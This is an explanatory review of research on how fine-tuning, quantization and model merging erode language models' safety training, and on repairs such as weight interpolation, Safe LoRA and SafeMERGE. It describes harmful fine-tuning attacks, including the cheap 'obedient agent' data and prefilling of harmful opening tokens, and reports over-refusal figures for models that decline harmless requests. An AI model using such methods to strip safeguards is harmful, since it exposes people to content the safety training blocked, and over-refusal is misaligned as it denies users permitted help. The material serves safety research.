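# Restoring a Language Model's Safety After Fine-Tuning, Quantization or Merging Has Damaged It

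## How does a model lose its safety, and what would count as getting it back?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Developers train a chat model in stages. Pretraining fits the weights to a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model is knowledgeable and fluent but does not reliably help people or avoid harm. Instruction tuning then trains the base model on requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer. Safety training is the part of this later work that deals with harm. Its most visible result is refusal, such as a short apology in response to a request for a phishing email. The weights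 saved after these stages are the aligned checkpoint.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them after safety training, and many people do, usually to save money or to adapt the model to a special task. If θ is the aligned checkpoint and Δ is the later change, users get the model θ + Δ. Safety training shaped only θ.

### Four ordinary changes

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's weights by a Δ chosen to make the answers in that dataset as probable as possible. If the dataset contains no harmful requests, nothing in the training objective rewards the model for still refusing them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a developer who turns an aligned model into a study aid for high-school students. The developer trusts the original safety training and takes no precautions,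 and the chatbot starts producing harmful material unrelated to schoolwork.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices beside each large one, whose product is Δ. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 32 trains about 262,000. This smaller change tends to damage safety less, but it can still do harm. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train a safety-tuned Llama model on 100 harmless examples. The model answered none of their harmful test requests before this training and about a quarter of them afterward.

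Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, every weight must take one of sixteen values, the file shrinks to about a quarter of its size, and Δ is the rounding error. The chat model on a phone is usually a quantized copy, often made by a third party, but the safety evaluation covered the original. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) points out that users take it on trust that the copy still refuses the same requests. In Kaya's tests, refusal weakened in one small model and strengthened in another.

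Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one without further training, in the simplest case by averaging them. Suppose someone averages a chat model that refuses harmful requests with a coding model that has stopped refusing them. The result takes half of its Δ from each parent, and the coding model's half can be enough to compromise the merged model's safety. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this in merges that included one misaligned model.

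### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues' paper of October 2023 made the problem widely known. By then, Meta had released the weights of Llama-2, and OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading data, without giving them the weights. The researchers collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each of the models' answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The rates below are the share of answers that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning.

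| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Each harmful example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. Training on ten of them through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20, and the attack on Llama-2 took five weight updates. The test prompts did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had generalized from ten examples to nearly every kind of harmful request.

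The "obedient agent" data contained nothing toxic. It consisted of ten handwritten conversations in which the assistant took on a new identity, promised absolute obedience, and carried out innocent tasks such as writing something funny about cats. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. Qi and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models with the same obedience prompt they had used in training, which makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. However, the unmodified models produced nothing harmful when given that prompt.

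The results for Alpaca and Dolly matter most for ordinary users, because both are general collections of instructions and answers. One pass of fine-tuning on either raised the harmfulness rate several times over. The damage was greater with higher learning rates and smaller batches. The models complied more readily with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, that the models forget their safety training or that training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, but did not decide between them.

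Fine-tuning can also undo the safety of newer models. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, which brought its rate of harmful answers to zero on a benchmark derived from Qi and colleagues' work. They then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and the rate rose to 85.7%. A Qwen2.5 model treated in the same way reached 72.4%. These rates are only loosely comparable with the 2023 results, because Guo and colleagues trained for five passes with a higher learning rate and small batches, close to the settings that Qi and colleagues had found more destructive. Models also differ in how easily they lose their safety. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 unsafe examples were enough to compromise Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 with LoRA, while Gemma 2 resisted that method. *Q-resafe* (2025) extends the three grades of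 data from fine-tuning to quantization methods that use their own example data.

### Measuring what was lost

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. If a model answers 66 of 330 harmful prompts harmfully, its ASR is 20%. In the table, Llama-2's 0.3% was a single prompt, and its 16.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 53. If the 330 prompts are a random draw from the harmful requests that people might make, an ASR of 20% has a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so a repair that changes it by two points may have had no effect.

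Most published figures come from static tests, in which every model gets the same prompts. An adaptive test searches for prompts that make a particular model fail, for instance by using that model's gradients to choose a string of characters to append to the request. A model that does well on a static test can still do badly on an adaptive one.

Another language model, the judge, nearly always decides which answers are harmful, because there are thousands to check. Judges make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote of three judges and report 0.84 agreement with human annotators. Kaya's single judge agreed with human labels on 78 to 90% of replies, depending on the model, but for one model it rated 21.1% of replies harmful when the human labels implied 38.3%. Much of that gap came from replies that hit a length limit just as they began to comply. *Jagged Robustness*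 (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports a 14.7% rate of harmful compliance for the unmodified Qwen3-4B under one judge and 35.9% under another, on different samples from the same benchmark. ASRs are therefore hard to compare across papers. Comparisons within a paper, with the same prompts and the same judge, are much more useful.

An assessment should cover utility as well as safety. Utility is how well the model still performs on its intended task and on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In Guo and colleagues' Llama experiment, the 100 harmless examples lowered MMLU accuracy from 66.5% to 52.5%, a real loss but a small one compared with the collapse in refusals.

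Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers measure it with prompts that sound risky but aren't. In one example from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), Llama-3-8B declined to help a user set up a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech.

A low ASR does not by itself show that a model has been repaired, because the model may be refusing harmless requests too. A model that refuses every message has an ASR of zero, but it is useless. Milder over-refusal occurs in practice. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of hardening the same model against attack. At comparable ASR, one version refused 66% of a set of harmless but toxic-sounding prompts and the other refused 99%, compared with 53% for the model before hardening. Standard utility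 benchmarks can miss this difference because many of them only check which of several listed answers the model rates as most probable, and a model can still pick the right answer on these tests while refusing harmless requests from real users.

Frequent refusal does not guarantee protection either. Across the 21 open models that Al Hasan and Biswas audited, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). Twenty-one models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

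*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) describes two standards for defences that aim to prevent the damage, and both can also be applied to repair. The stricter standard requires the model to be as safe as it was before the attack. The weaker one requires only that it be safer than an attacked model without the defence, which Rosati and colleagues don't consider enough to count as a real defence. A repair that lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate (ASR) from 88.8% to 20% would be a large improvement, but it would still fall short of the stricter standard because the model started at 1.8%. A full repair would return ASR and over-refusal to the aligned checkpoint's levels and preserve whatever the fine-tuning was meant to achieve.

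### Two meanings of restored safety

Even a model that met this standard would have recovered only what the tests cover. "Restored safety" can mean that the model again refuses harmful requests, or that it again has good dispositions in general, such as being honest, giving sound advice in answer to innocent questions, and not working against its users when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A model can have either without the other, most strikingly in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broad harmful behaviour.

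Choudhary and colleagues show a separation between refusing a request and judging it. They trained one copy of a small Gemma model to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-step scale and another to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. The grading copy graded 77.0% of the requests correctly and refused 0.8% of the jailbreaks, while the refusing copy graded 0.8% correctly and refused 88.0%. Merging the two produced models that refused 81 to 85% of the jailbreaks but graded at most 12.9% of the requests correctly. Guessing among four grades would give about 25%, so the merged models had probably stopped producing usable grades, and the experiment doesn't show whether they still distinguished levels of harm internally. It does show that a high refusal rate is weak evidence of good judgment. Agnihotri and colleagues found similarly uneven effects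 after 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-4B, which raised compliance by 11 points for deceptive requests and 4.3 points for plainly unsafe ones.

Most repair studies measure only refusal. Guo and colleagues count harmful answers to harmful prompts, as do Zhang and colleagues, who use 1,900 unsafe questions from four benchmarks. A good result on such a test supports the claim that refusal has returned, but showing that the model's dispositions have been restored requires a different kind of evidence.

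### What a repair takes as its standard

Nothing in a damaged model marks which of its behaviours are damaged. Every repair therefore needs a reference from outside the damage that shows what safe behaviour, or in one case unsafe behaviour, looks like. Six kinds of reference are in use.

| Reference | What it supplies | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned checkpoint | The exact weights before the damage | The repairer may not have it, or may not know which one it was |
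| Pretrained base model | The starting point from which safety training departed | It has had no safety training itself |
| Deliberately unsafe copy | A picture of what to move away from | It shows only the kinds of harm that its maker trained into it |
| Safety data | Harmful requests with good responses | Coverage and quality vary |
| Outside judge | A verdict on each answer | It has blind spots of its own |
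| The model's own judgment | A verdict with no outside help | The damage may have reached the judgment too |

Any repair method should be judged by which of these references it relies on and what happens when that reference is missing or corrupt. A company that fine-tuned its own copy of an open model can download the aligned checkpoint, but may not be able to get the data used to align it. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that developers' original safety datasets are generally inaccessible and that substitutes are typically of lower quality. Zhang and colleagues consider a service provider in a worse position, which takes a model from an untrusted third party and must make it safe before deployment. The provider may have only the uploader's account of what the model was before, and no assurance that the version offered as the original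 is clean.

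## Is the safe behaviour erased, or only overridden?

A damaged model with a high attack success rate (ASR) may have lost what it needs to refuse, or it may still have all of it but a newer behaviour overrides it. If the ability to refuse is still there, a handful of examples or a small change to the weights can make the model refuse again, and even a poor reference may be good enough. If the ability is gone, the repair has to teach it again, and the repaired model will be only as safe as the material it learns from.

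### Recovery as a test

One test is to measure how much training it takes to restore the safe behaviour. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten of the "obedient agent" conversations, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then had the undamaged model write refusals to ten harmful requests and trained the damaged model on those, which brought the score back to about 99%. Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, so the researchers thought it implausible that ten conversations had erased its effects. They use the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where performance disappears but the underlying knowledge remains.

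The test is cleaner for facts. Zheng and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so retraining could help only with facts that the weights still held. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and to 96% for a model that had finished training on the new people.

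A model trained to refuse ten requests may also refuse others, whether or not it ever had safety training, just as training on ten harmful examples generalizes to other harmful requests. The proper control would use the same ten refusals to train a model that had never learned to refuse. Without that control, a fast recovery shows that refusal is easy to teach, which helps anyone repairing a model, but it is weak evidence that the behaviour was there all along. Stronger evidence has to come from examining the model's internals.

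### What 100 harmless examples changed

Guo and colleagues started from three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the released Instruct model, a copy trained on 256 further safety examples, and a copy trained on about 10,000. They fine-tuned each on harmless Alpaca data, and did the same with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the Llama results before fine-tuning, after 100 Alpaca examples, and after 5,000.

| Version | Fine-tuning | ASR (%) | MMLU (%) |
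|---|---|---|---|
| As released | All weights | 6.2 → 75.4 → 71.2 | 68.6 → 55.0 → 28.0 |
| 256 safety examples | All weights | 0 → 85.7 → 74.8 | 66.5 → 52.5 → 30.6 |
| 256 safety examples | LoRA | 0 → 24.5 → 58.8 | 66.5 → 67.5 → 64.5 |
| 10,000 safety examples | All weights | 0 → 59.6 → 67.6 | 63.1 → 47.2 → 27.6 |
| 10,000 safety examples | LoRA | 0 → 11.0 → 31.2 | 63.1 → 65.3 → 63.2 |

Earlier work attributed the damage to a few outlier examples whose gradients oppose the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with that training. For the version with 256 safety examples, the attack success rate (ASR) still reached 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples. Conflict makes the damage worse, but ordinary data can do substantial damage even when there is little conflict.

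Another hypothesis is that pretraining gives a model its internal representations of harmful content, and safety training mainly connects those representations to refusal. On this view, fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the representations intact but disrupts their connection to refusal near the output.

Part of Guo and colleagues' evidence is Fisher sharpness, which measures how easily a small change to one layer's weights disrupts the model's refusals. If a layer has sharpness λ, a change of size α in the worst possible direction shifts the model's answers by about ½λα², so the same change shifts them ten times as much in a layer that is ten times as sharp. To estimate λ, they paired harmful requests with the refusals the model should give, took the gradient of each refusal's log-probability, averaged the outer products of these gradients into a matrix, and found its largest eigenvalue.

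Safety training had lowered the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's output matrix but stayed low in the middle layers. Sharpness for a science-question task rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues also found that a few directions accounted for most of the safety curvature, which may be why so little data can strengthen or weaken refusal.

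The 11.2-fold rise in sharpness may be partly a result of the model's loss of refusal behaviour rather than its cause. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability tends to grow when the refusal becomes improbable, so a model that has stopped refusing will look sharper for that reason alone.

### Following the refusal through the layers

Two further tests examined what the model computes when it receives a harmful request. Llama-3.1-8B passes each token through 32 layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final step converts the last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers can apply that final step early, for example after layer 10 or 20, to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

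Guo and colleagues measured a refusal margin at each layer, at the position where the answer begins. The margin is the highest score among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest score among a set of compliance tokens. In the aligned model, it became positive in the late layers. The refusal signal survived in the damaged model, where the refusal score still climbed through the middle and late layers. But the compliance score climbed earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive.

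The logit lens only reads hidden states, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing them. They ran the aligned and damaged models on the same harmful request, copied the hidden state after one layer from the aligned model into the damaged one, and let the damaged model finish the computation. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the difference in refusal margin between the two models. Copying from the damaged model into the aligned one made the aligned model's margin negative.

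Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layer is the main cause of the change. The 96.9% figure is not strong evidence for this, because almost nothing happens after the last layer except the conversion into token scores, so copying its output comes close to copying the answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, treat a last-layer copy as the method's ceiling and test how early a copy begins to work. They damaged six models by fine-tuning them on harmful examples with LoRA, and copied the hidden states of every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal reached half the ceiling when the copy was made at about layer 15 of 32. The upper half of that damaged model could still turn a healthy intermediate state into a refusal, so much of the effective damage lies in the lower layers. The attacks in the two studies differ too much for this result to refute Guo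 and colleagues, but it shows that refusal does not always fail at the last layer.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

The largest test of this question so far is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The study trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to tell harmful from harmless requests in eight aligned models. It then applied the same probes, without retraining, to 138 copies of those models that had gone through harmless fine-tuning. This tests whether the information about harmfulness is still in the same place as in the aligned model, whereas retraining a probe on each copy would show only that the information was somewhere in the model.

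They read the hidden states at two places. At the last token of the user's request, the frozen probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 copies, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The second place was the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows the request and starts the assistant's turn. There, the median separation was 38% of its original size in copies whose harmful compliance had risen by at least ten percentage points, and 87% in the rest. Copies with larger rises in compliance tended to keep less of the separation (a rank correlation of −0.87).

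One example is a request for instructions on robbing a bank. Llama-3.1-8B refuses it, and still refuses after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, but after fine-tuning on Alpaca it produces a plan. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one 1, the probe's reading at the end of the template was 1.02 in the aligned model, 1.01 after the mathematics and 0.52 after Alpaca. In five of the eight models this change was visible by halfway through the network, another sign that it is not confined to the last layer.

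After fine-tuning, a model can still recognise harmful text well enough for a safeguard to use. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into a half-written answer. A probe classifies the hidden state at those tokens, and the answer is stopped if it looks harmful. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning on Gemma 2, this method still stopped more than 99% of answers that began with 100 harmful tokens. After harmful fine-tuning, it stopped about 90%. With the original Gemma 2, it wrongly stopped answers to 0.4% of harmless prompts that sound risky. The method changes no weights, but the probe needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations.

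However, a model can recognise harm without safety training. Lee and colleagues also ran their probes on three base models that had received no safety training. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts nearly as well in these models (scoring 0.907 to 0.944) as in their aligned descendants (0.946 to 0.976), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of what the probes find therefore comes from pretraining. Safety training adds the link from recognising harm to refusing, and fine-tuning does alter that link.

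In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction, which is one part of the link between recognising harm and refusing. It is the average difference between a model's hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying it makes a model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. During fine-tuning on reasoning problems and general dialogue, the direction rotated away from its original orientation in all three models they studied. It changed fastest in the first pass through the data, and the change was strong in the deep layers. A penalty that limited this drift also reduced the loss of safety. "Overridden" is therefore a fair description of what happens to the model's recognition of harm, but it doesn't fully describe the link to refusal, which survives in a changed form.

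### The first few tokens

Cao and colleagues saw the separation shrink at the end of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues had already argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

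A model writes each token in the light of the ones before it. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is therefore a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token)

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model starts one multiplied by the probability that it continues once started. Training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, while the second stays close to where pretraining left it. The model is then safe only as long as it opens with a refusal. Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models on harmful answers and found that the two differed sharply in the first few tokens and much less afterward. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

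The training data partly explain this. People who write example answers almost never start helping with a crime and then change their minds, so the data contain few refusals that begin mid-answer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, add that the training signal weakens later in an answer, which leaves more of the base model's preferences in place there.

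If refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a response, a few weight updates can remove it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first tokens changed most. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning cut the probability that a model opens with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models.

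In the most persuasive result, Qi and colleagues repeated the harmful fine-tuning with an added penalty that kept the model's probabilities close to those of the aligned checkpoint. The penalty was strong on the first five tokens and weak on the rest. The attack success rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it.

Shallow refusal is common but not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of safety training that, at positions 20 to 100 of the answer, suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. But deeper refusal is not enough by itself to keep a model safe. Qi and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model to refuse even after its answer had begun harmfully, and fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety.

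### How little it takes to restore refusal

Both accounts predict that a little training should restore refusal, and in Guo and colleagues' experiments it did. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

Guo and colleagues also restored some refusal without any training, by forcing each answer to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. A fixed phrase contains no knowledge of safety, so they infer that the knowledge must still have been in the model.

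A control in the 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues weakens that inference. They gave refusal openings to base models with no safety training. When the Llama-2 base model had to begin with "I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it dropped to 2.1%. A model learns from pretraining that a refusal usually follows an opening apology. Guo and colleagues' comparison of two Llama versions is better evidence. Both versions had the same origin and the same damage, but the one with more safety training responded far better to the phrase, so some of that training probably survived the fine-tuning. The phrase is useless as a repair because it would also put an apology at the start of every harmless answer.

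### Where more than refusal is lost

After 5,000 examples, the released Llama model had lost more than its refusals. Its MMLU score had fallen from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The 50 safety examples didn't reverse this drop. In the version with 256 safety examples, refusal returned completely, but MMLU rose only from 30.6% to 32.7%. With LoRA in the same version, MMLU stayed at 64.5% while ASR still rose to 58.8%, so a model can lose its refusals while keeping most of its knowledge.

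Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied facts rather than refusal, but the mechanism they propose in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* would fit both kinds of damage. Stored facts share some structure, so the first updates on new data push all of them in the same direction. The model can't retrieve them, but their relative positions hardly change, and removing the common shift brings them back. Each fact also drifts a little on its own. These separate drifts accumulate, and no single correction undoes them. If refusal behaves similarly, a repair will be easy after a short fine-tuning run and harder after a long one. Some of the lost MMLU accuracy may also be recoverable, but training on 50 refusals is not a good way to test that.

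Guo and colleagues also tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters, using English prompts. Their layer-by-layer tests used a single Llama version and covered only the start of the answer. Their results also don't cover the persona-related features that researchers studying broad misalignment look for inside a model.

They also did not measure over-refusal, so the 0% attack success rate after recovery may come partly from the model refusing too much. One repair that Lee and colleagues tested brought refusal of harmful requests back to 98%, but the repaired model also refused 66% of harmless ones.

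## Can the weights be moved back toward a safe checkpoint?

Since ten safety examples were enough to restore refusal in some of Guo and colleagues' models, a small correction made directly to the weights might work too. The simplest is weight interpolation, a weighted average of the damaged model and the aligned checkpoint:

repaired weights = (1 − α) × damaged + α × aligned

The repairer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, where 0 changes nothing and 1 removes the fine-tuning entirely. Suppose one weight was 0.40 in the aligned checkpoint and 0.70 after fine-tuning. With α = 0.5, the repaired weight is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55, which keeps half of the 0.30 change made by fine-tuning.

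The same happens to every other weight, so the damaged model θ + Δ becomes θ + (1 − α)Δ. This shrinks the changes that taught the model medicine by the same factor as the changes that weakened its refusals.

The change in behaviour need not shrink in proportion to the change in weights, however. Suppose the refusal margin at the start of the answer was +2 in the aligned model and −1 in the damaged one. If the margin changes linearly with the weights, it is +0.5 at α = 0.5, so the model refuses again even though half of the weight change remains. Interpolation is a good repair when refusal returns at an α low enough to keep most of the new skill.

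Weight averaging was popular in image classification before anyone used it to repair safety. In 2022, researchers showed that a "model soup", made by averaging the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same starting point, could beat the best single model. In related work, averaging a fine-tuned classifier with the model it started from recovered robustness lost during fine-tuning.

Farn, Su and colleagues applied this to safety in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They fine-tuned an aligned model on a new task and merged the result with the original model. The merge reduced the loss of safety and needed no safety data.

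Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, tested a version of this merge on four models. They fine-tuned each model separately on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They then used a safety classifier to identify harmful answers to DirectHarm, a collection of harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on GSM8K raised accuracy from 73.8% to 78.2% and the share of harmful answers from 11.3% to 28.3%. After the merge, accuracy was 77.1% and 13.5% of answers were harmful, so the merge kept about three-quarters of the accuracy gain and removed almost nine-tenths of the increase in harmful answers. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, it kept only half of the gain and removed little more than half of the increase.

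These figures test Farn and colleagues' method only approximately. The formula in *SafeMERGE* adds half of each aligned weight to the damaged one instead of averaging the two. In the example above, this would turn 0.70 into 0.90, which is farther from the aligned value. Most of the merged models' scores fall between those of their two parents, so the software probably averaged the weights.

### Safe LoRA: filtering the update

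A more selective repair could leave most of the fine-tuning alone and correct only the parts that did the damage. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), who present *SafeTune*, a software library of such repairs, warn that the more targeted an edit is, the more it depends on correctly identifying where safety is located in the model.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) looks for the damage one layer at a time, by comparing the update that fine-tuning made to each layer, ΔW, with the change that alignment training had made to it earlier.

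1. Subtract an unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. The pair is usually a chat model and its base model. V is a safety vector, which other methods add to a damaged model directly.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by C keeps mainly the part of the update that lies along the directions in which alignment training changed the layer most.
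3. Compute the cosine similarity ρ between ΔW and CΔW. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. If ρ is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave the layer as it is.

Suppose a layer's update has two entries, (3, 4), and alignment training changed only the first of the two corresponding weights, by 1. Then CΔW is (3, 0), and ρ is 3/5, or 0.6. With τ = 0.7 the method discards the 4, and with τ = 0.5 it keeps the whole update.

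Hsu and colleagues hypothesize that updates which stray from V's directions cause the loss of safety. But V contains everything that turned a base model into a chat assistant, including its conversational manner, so safety is only part of it. Seth and colleagues also cite work which found that safety updates and capability updates can't be separated linearly.

The mathematics is also inexact. C is a fast substitute for a true projection, Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which took about 250 times as long to compute. A true projection keeps some directions whole and removes the rest, whereas C rescales each direction and can shrink the whole update. If V is square and invertible, Ĉ is the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues still got good results with both C and Ĉ, so projection onto a "safety subspace" doesn't fully explain why the method works.

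The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after the repair. The unmodified model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.0%.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8 → 3.0 | 4.54 → 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5 → 8.8 | 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Dialogue summaries only | 9.7 → 3.9 | 49.6% → 51.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 86.7 → 6.7 | 5.06 → 5.62 |

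Utility is a GPT-4 rating from 1 to 10 in the first and last rows, and word overlap with reference summaries in the other two. ASR here is the share of answers without a refusal phrase, which can overstate the harm. For example, the Alpaca model had an ASR of 86.7% but an average harmfulness score of only 2.25 out of 5.

The first row shows the most dramatic result but is the least informative. Hsu and colleagues applied the projection to every layer in that test, and the repaired model scored almost exactly the same as the original on both safety and utility. The model had been trained only on harmful examples, so it had no new skill to lose, and deleting the update would have worked just as well.

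The mixed data are a better test because the method also had to preserve the model's summarizing skill. Projecting 7 layers, about 11% of the total, removed most of the damage and kept nearly all of that skill, on which the original model scored 34%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hsu and colleagues had to project about 35% of the layers, and ASR fell only from 20.6% to 10.3%, compared with 6.4% in the original model. They attribute the difference to Llama-3's weaker alignment, which makes V a poorer guide. In Djuhera and colleagues' tests, Safe LoRA preserved task skill well but left more harmful answers than the full merge did.

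### When the checkpoint is not safe enough

Djuhera and colleagues object to merging with an instruct model, partly because it reduces the skill gained from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on PubMedQA had raised Llama-2's accuracy from 55.2% to 72.6%, and the merge cut it to 64.5%. On TeleData, a set of telecommunications questions, accuracy had risen from 29.0% to 38.7% and fell back to 32.4%. Because interpolation averages the weights, some loss of this kind is likely at any α large enough to have a meaningful effect.

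Djuhera and colleagues also object that merging depends on the instruct model already being safe. "Instruct" means only that a model follows instructions, and some instruct models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, have had little safety training. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) supports this objection. It reports that Safe LoRA performed poorly with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model, so the researchers used Zephyr-7B instead. Models with more safety training also differ in how safe they are. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 5.0% of the DirectHarm requests and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct to 18.2%.

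How much this matters depends on the goal. The original model's level of safety, however modest, is a reasonable target for someone who only wants to undo the effects of fine-tuning, but making the model safe enough to deploy may require a higher standard.

Djuhera and colleagues made a separate safe model from each instruct model by training a LoRA adapter (a set of small added matrices) on public examples of harmful requests with safe answers. They tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples, and 500 or 1,000 worked best. Qwen-2's rate of harmful answers was 6.8% with 500 examples and 9.2% with 2,500. The adapter contains nothing specific to a task, so one adapter can repair every model fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

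SafeMERGE then uses Safe LoRA's cosine test to find the layers that need repair. Layers that pass keep their update. In a layer that fails, the method mixes in the safe adapter:

new update = (1 − α) × task update + α × safe update

Suppose the task update moved a weight by +0.30 and the safe update moved it by −0.10. With α = 0.2, the new update is 0.24 − 0.02 = 0.22. Plain interpolation at the same α would give 0.24, so the safe adapter moves the weight back by a further 0.02. Djuhera and colleagues used an α of 0.2 for the Llama models and 0.3 for Qwen-2, with thresholds between 0.65 and 0.75. At those settings, SafeMERGE changed 28 of Llama-2's 64 adapted matrices and 34 of the 56 in the Qwen models. Changing only eight matrices was enough to reduce harmful answers substantially.

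The next table shows GSM8K accuracy, followed by the percentage of harmful answers on DirectHarm.

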